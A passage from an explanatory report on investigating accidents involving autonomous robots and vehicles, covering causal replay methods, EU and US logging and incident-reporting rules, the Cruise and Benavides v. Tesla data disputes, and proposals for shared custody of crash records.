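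Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed other methods that change a step and continue the run, and found no report of how closely an unchanged rerun matched the original. One of these methods, Causal Agent Replay, had been validated only on two artificial causal models. A firm challenging a replay could reasonably begin by asking for a comparison between an unchanged rerun and the original.

If exact replay is impossible, for example because a planner uses a language model on another company's servers, Audita repeats the run many times and compares how often the harm occurs. It reports a cause only if the observed fall in risk is at least

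δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / 2n)

where δ is the set margin, α is the accepted chance of a false finding, and n is the number of reruns of each version. Suppose δ is 5 percentage points and α is 5%. With 100 reruns of each version, the observed fall must be at least 35 points. With 1,000, it must be at least 14. If the rack falls in 90% of runs with the planner's message and 70% without it, 100 reruns are too few to report the message as a cause.

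This formula covers only chance variation between reruns. If the company has updated its language model since the accident, 1,000 reruns will give a precise answer about the wrong model. Audita therefore also reports how many of the rerun's actions match the recorded ones.

The time needed to search for causes is also a practical limit. The search takes 0.92 seconds with 8 interacting messages or omissions and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each one added. At that rate, 20 would take a little over an hour and 30 would take about 47 days. Investigators of a large incident would have to leave some out of the search, and the firms involved might disagree about which.

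### Who decides what the duty was?

Even with a perfect record and an exact replay, people could still dispute the duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict must always include the standard used to reach it.

In the warehouse example, one standard might require each machine to follow its own specification. A stricter standard might also require carts to report new routes and the monitor to request the carts' positions before it leaves an aisle open.

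| Agent | Degree of responsibility | Following its specification | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1 | Involved, no breach | Culpable |
| Cart A | ½ | Involved, no breach | Involved, no breach |
| Cart B | ½ | Involved, no breach | Culpable |

The last two columns describe the same accident under different standards. The monitor's supplier will argue for the first standard and the injured worker's lawyer for the second, and signing or replaying cannot settle which is right.

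The arithmetic test involves the same choice, though less obviously. Audita scored slightly better without the correct answers because the researchers had decided that an agent is not at fault for an honest mistake. If they had counted any wrong answer as a fault, the version with the correct answers would probably have scored better. Strict liability under the European product rules is closer to the second view. A finding of "involved, no breach" might therefore help a firm defend against a negligence claim but do little against a defective product claim.

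Firms could reduce the dispute by agreeing on their duties before an accident. Audita requires them to register these duties in a form that a program can check. Nobody could then choose a standard after the accident to suit the party they wanted to blame. But firms that write their own duties have a reason to make them undemanding, and their list will have gaps, as a runtime monitor's rules do. If nobody had registered a duty to report learned routes, Audita would find that the monitor and both carts were involved in the worker's injury but that none of them had breached a duty. Her lawyer would then have to argue about what the firms should have foreseen.

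## Who holds the record, and for what may it be used?

The firms hold the logs that the worker's lawyer needs to argue about what the firms should have foreseen. A safety investigator wants the same logs to help prevent the next accident, and a regulator wants them to check whether the machines meet the rules. The firms want to use them to correct their products without helping competitors or claimants. European law will soon require machines like the carts to keep more data, but it gives access to that data mainly to authorities.

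### One year of decisions, five years of versions

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and contains two rules on records. If a machine's behaviour can evolve, its maker must build it to record data on the decisions of its safety software, and these data must be kept for one year. The control system must also log interventions and every version of safety software uploaded after the sale, and each entry must be kept for five years after the upload. Under both rules, the data may be used "exclusively" to show that the machine meets the regulation, and only when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

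The one-year rule covers less than an investigator would want, because it applies only to software that performs a safety function, meaning one designed to remove or reduce a risk. That probably includes the carts' detection of fixed obstacles, but not cart B's choice of route, which was meant to save time, or the planner's decision to send cart A into the aisle. The version log can show which release was running, but it may not preserve a copy of that release.

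Data kept for only a year may also be deleted before the time to sue runs out. The Product Liability Directive generally gives a claimant three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known of the harm, the defect and the firm responsible. Suppose the rack fell on 1 March 2027. The cart maker could lawfully let the decision data expire on 1 March 2028, while the worker was still recovering or waiting for an insurer's reply. Her lawyer would have to demand before then that the firms preserve the data.

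If the data still exist, the parties could disagree about the word "exclusively". A firm might read it as a ban on any other use, including use in court. The worker's lawyer would read it as explaining why manufacturers must build the recorder, with no effect on what a court may order. No court has had to choose between these readings yet, but the second seems better, because the directive's disclosure rules cover relevant evidence that a defendant has and make no exception for machine logs. The first reading would also make the best evidence about the accident available only to an authority that has no power to compensate the worker.

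The regulation doesn't specify who keeps the data either. The log may be in the cart, on the warehouse's server or in the maker's cloud. If it is in the cart, the employer controls it and may worry about its own liability.

She could instead complain to the authority and hope that it requests the log. The authority might find that the recorder was missing, which would help her obtain a presumption of defect, but it would not have to give her the data. The regulation also lets the authority, but not her, request the safety software's source code when needed to check compliance.

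### Which robots the AI Act still covers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has broader rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. Its logging rule, which the European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The rule sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a robot's log could comply without recording why the robot made a particular movement.

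The supplier must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. The organisation using the system has a similar duty. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

The supplier must also report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a general limit of 15 days after the supplier or user learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The supplier must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before the investigation alters the system in any way that could affect a later search for causes.

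That last rule would be valuable for adaptive robots, but it is narrower than a duty to preserve the policy. It restricts investigations that alter the system, not ordinary learning, so a cart could keep learning from the collision while its maker prepared the report.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's main high-risk duties and changed which products they cover. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as employment and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery joined road vehicles and aircraft in a group of products to which very little of the Act applies directly.

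| System | Logging, retention and incident duties |
|---|---|
| Warehouse cart | None directly from the AI Act; the Commission must add matching duties to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Robotaxi or delivery drone | None directly; future EU vehicle and aviation rules must take the logging requirement into account |
| Surgical robot, if high-risk as a medical device | Logging and retention from 2 August 2028; most incident reports go through medical device law instead |
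| Software that assigns warehouse staff their tasks on the basis of their behaviour | All three, with the high-risk rules applying from 2 December 2027 |

The last row matters because the exemption for machinery is limited. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, applies the exemption to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, and does not mention those that are high-risk because of how people use them. If the warehouse's planner also assigned work to staff based on their past behaviour, its supplier could have duties under the AI Act that the cart maker did not.

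The rules for machinery are more useful to future investigators than those for vehicles and drones. For machinery, the Commission must carry over the Act's rules on keeping logs and reporting incidents, as well as its technical requirement for logging. For aviation, it must carry over only the technical requirements. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) adds that negotiators also considered exempting medical devices and toys, but left them under the Act.

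Until the Commission acts, warehouse carts will spend about eighteen months under the Machinery Regulation with no equivalent of the AI Act's incident reports. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, notes that the regulation's safety requirements apply in full in the meantime. The maker would therefore have to build the recorder, but the Act's reporting deadlines would not apply after an injury.

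The article on incident reports has applied on paper since 2 August 2026, because the EU did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so the reporting duty probably doesn't apply to any system yet. Older models may be exempt for longer. If one unit of a model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the supplier can go on selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether months of learning could amount to such a change.

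### Crash reports to NHTSA

American crash reporting started earlier and makes more information public. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

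| | NHTSA's order, June 2025 version | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A qualifying crash on a public road | Death, serious injury or other serious harm linked to a high-risk system |
| Deadline | Five days, or the next monthly report | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, two in special cases |
| Readers | The public, with some parts withheld | Authorities |
| Near misses without harm | Not covered | Not covered |

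The company writes these reports as summaries and keeps the camera images and logs unless NHTSA asks for them. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description. In 2025, the published reports on Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had their descriptions blanked out. Without the version and the description, an outsider can count a fleet's crashes but can't tell whether an update caused them.

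The order doesn't cover warehouses. American employers must tell the workplace safety regulator about a death within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24, but the report need not identify a robot's software. Neither system covers an event like the Austin school bus incident, in which the robotaxi hit nobody. NHTSA obtained the video and software details in that inquiry by sending Waymo a specific demand.

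### What Cruise told its regulators

A report can be filed on time and still omit the main fact. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

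Cruise had video of the whole sequence by the next morning. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging when its staff met officials from NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other bodies that day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose inquiry Cruise commissioned and published in January 2024, the staff intended to let the video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging aloud. A poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing that part of the video.

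The DMV gave a harsher account. It said the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped, that it learned of the dragging from another agency, and that it received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. Quinn Emanuel had earlier blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but had not found that employees set out to deceive regulators.

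The recorder worked in this case, and engineers used its data to find the software fault, for which Cruise recalled 950 cars. The failure was in getting the record to the people responsible for public safety. If the DMV had received its own copy on 3 October, nobody would have needed to argue about what was shown on a video call. A shorter deadline would not have helped, since Cruise knew the missing fact before it filed anything.

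### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

In the second dispute, Tesla told the court that it didn't have the data. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. While he was bent down looking for his phone, the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

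The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains what should have happened to the data. After a crash, the car's computer packs its Autopilot data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's system unpacks the file, spreads the contents across its servers and indexes them. Engineers can then make a video showing what the car's systems detected, processed and commanded.

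The dead woman's estate and Angulo started asking for these data in May 2023. Tesla produced camera video and some logs. It said it had searched for the snapshot under the two identifiers it normally used, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, while the Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, Tesla told the court that it had no further log data.

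The plaintiffs obtained those computers in August 2024, and both sides inspected them that October. Tesla extracted more logs but no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the complete snapshot and discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. According to a Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025), a hacker known as greentheonly found the key data, marked for deletion, within minutes on a copy of the computer's contents.

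Tesla conceded that it had had the snapshot all along, but said that failing to find it was a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. The plaintiffs alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the data from its servers, and that the company had talked a police investigator out of requesting the data. They asked the judge to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She granted part of their motion in April 2025, but the question of a defect still went to a jury. According to a summary of a press report by the law firm Singleton Schreiber, a Tesla software manager said at the trial that the data had probably been deleted or moved by accident, but could not explain how.

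The plaintiffs said the late logs included two minutes of radar data and would prove that the radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away. A car takes nearly four seconds to cover that distance at 62 mph.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million for the estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* mentions the suggestions of deleted data when discussing the punitive award, but the verdict doesn't show how much they influenced the jury. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

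The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 and Tesla appealed. That July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would force carmakers to adopt non-standard features. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The appeal was still pending in August 2026. Whatever the outcome of the appeal, the court's account of the snapshot shows that much depended on the second copy in police custody.

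The case also shows that the new European retention periods might have done little to preserve the crash data. The plaintiffs first asked for the data four years after the crash. Under a one-year rule, Tesla could lawfully have deleted them three years before that request. Under the AI Act's six-month minimum, it could have deleted them before anyone filed a lawsuit.

### Inspectors who may take the evidence

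Britain has given independent investigators their own powers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to appoint inspectors for incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. They can enter premises, take evidence and require people to provide information. As in British air, rail and marine investigations, their purpose is to understand and reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability.

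An inspector investigating a crash like Cruise's could therefore demand the original video on the first day instead of waiting for the company's summary. The Act also makes it a crime for a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle to give the authorities false safety information, or to withhold safety information in certain circumstances. Individuals can go to prison for up to two years, or up to 14 if the offence leads to a death or serious injury. By comparison, Cruise was fined $500,000, a small amount for a subsidiary of General Motors.

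The inspectors have not been tested. The government planned to bring the full scheme, which covers only road vehicles, into force in the second half of 2027. The inspectors will need staff who can interpret a learned policy. An injured person will still need a court or an insurer to establish liability, and may have to ask the company separately for the same data.

### Reasons for leaving the record with the company

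Privacy is the strongest argument for letting companies keep the records, or at least for strictly limiting anyone else's custody of them. A robotaxi films passersby who never agreed to use the service, and American police have already used robotaxi footage to investigate unrelated crimes. A public archive of every fleet's images would make such investigations much easier. In a warehouse, the logs show how staff move and when they rest. The exoskeleton in the Bristol trial recorded muscle activity, which an employer could use to judge how hard a worker was working.

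But privacy is also a reason to give injured people access. Under European data protection law, the worker can ask for a copy of images that show her. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to much of the data those products generate. Here the user would normally be the warehouse, which owns or rents the carts. The Act could therefore help the employer obtain the carts' sensor readings, but it would not give the worker a right of her own. The Act also excludes much of what a company infers from the raw data, which may include the reasons for a decision.

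Companies also have a real interest in protecting their trade secrets. A competitor with enough recorded inputs and actions could train a copy of a policy without seeing the original. Authorities that obtain source code or business secrets under the AI Act must keep them confidential, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* shows. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and if tests and documents have proved insufficient, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The source code of a learned driving system may still reveal little without its weights.

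Secrecy claims can also go too far. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that they make the AI Act harder to enforce. Courts can already protect genuine secrets, so secrecy is a better reason to control access to the record than to refuse it. The argument is weakest for facts that would be of little use to a competitor, such as the time of a braking command or the software version in use.

Security is a reason both for and against storing records centrally. A central store holding the logs and policies of many fleets would attract attackers, who could search a stolen policy for scenes that make it fail. Leaving each record with its company avoids creating that single target, but the company then holds the only copy and may lose it, as Tesla said had happened, or may want to get rid of it.

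We can't tell from Cruise and Benavides how often company custody fails, because they are only two disputes, both about road vehicles in the United States, and companies that hand over everything promptly seldom make the news. Tesla had similar trouble in another wrongful-death case in 2025, in which, Electrek reports, a judge found "not credible" its claim that it could not locate any test incident reports. These cases are still enough to reject a system in which the defendant has the only copy of the record and also gets to say whether it exists.

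### Shared custody

Several arrangements would avoid both that system and a public archive. In the simplest, when an incident triggers a recording, the machine could send a regulator a receipt with the time, size and hash of each file, and the company's server could send another when it receives the files. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the images. If Tesla's servers had issued such a receipt in 2019, the plaintiffs could have shown in May 2023 that the company had received the snapshot. But a receipt can't restore a deleted file, and Cruise's regulators needed the video itself.

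A stronger arrangement is to deposit an encrypted copy with an independent custodian and divide the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to do this so that, for example, any two of three holders can recover a key but one alone can't. Suppose the key is 42. The custodian picks a random slope, say 5, and uses the line

y = 42 + 5x

The company gets the line's value at x = 1, which is 47. The regulator gets 52, the value at x = 2, and a court officer gets 57, the value at x = 3. The company and the court officer can together work out the slope, (57 − 47) / 2 = 5, and then the key, 47 − 5 = 42. The company alone can't find the key, because lines through its one point could give any key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key. Either the custodian must also destroy its own copy of the key, or the machine must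 divide the key before sending the file.

With this arrangement, the regulator and the court officer could open an accident record without the company's consent, but a curious official or a hacker with only one share could not. The custodian would still need rules about which incidents justify opening a file, and these should cover requests from injured people. It would also have to store data for as long as people can sue, which is affordable if it keeps only short recordings of incidents.

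A company's policy may be too valuable to deposit. Investigators could instead run it on the company's premises, under supervision, and take away only the results. Since the company would control the computer, they would first have to check that an unchanged rerun matched the original record. If the company refused, a court could allow the claimant's expert to do the same under a confidentiality order.

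The remaining conflict is over how the record may be used. Engineers may keep quiet if lawyers can obtain what they say, but a lawyer's later access doesn't change the camera images and motor commands that a robot records. The machine's data and people's statements about them could therefore be subject to different rules. American practice after transport accidents already comes close to this, because lawyers can use the factual reports of the NTSB's investigators but not the board's conclusions. In the warehouse, the injured worker's lawyer would get the carts' logs, and the engineer who set the monitor's threshold could explain that choice to a safety investigator in confidence.
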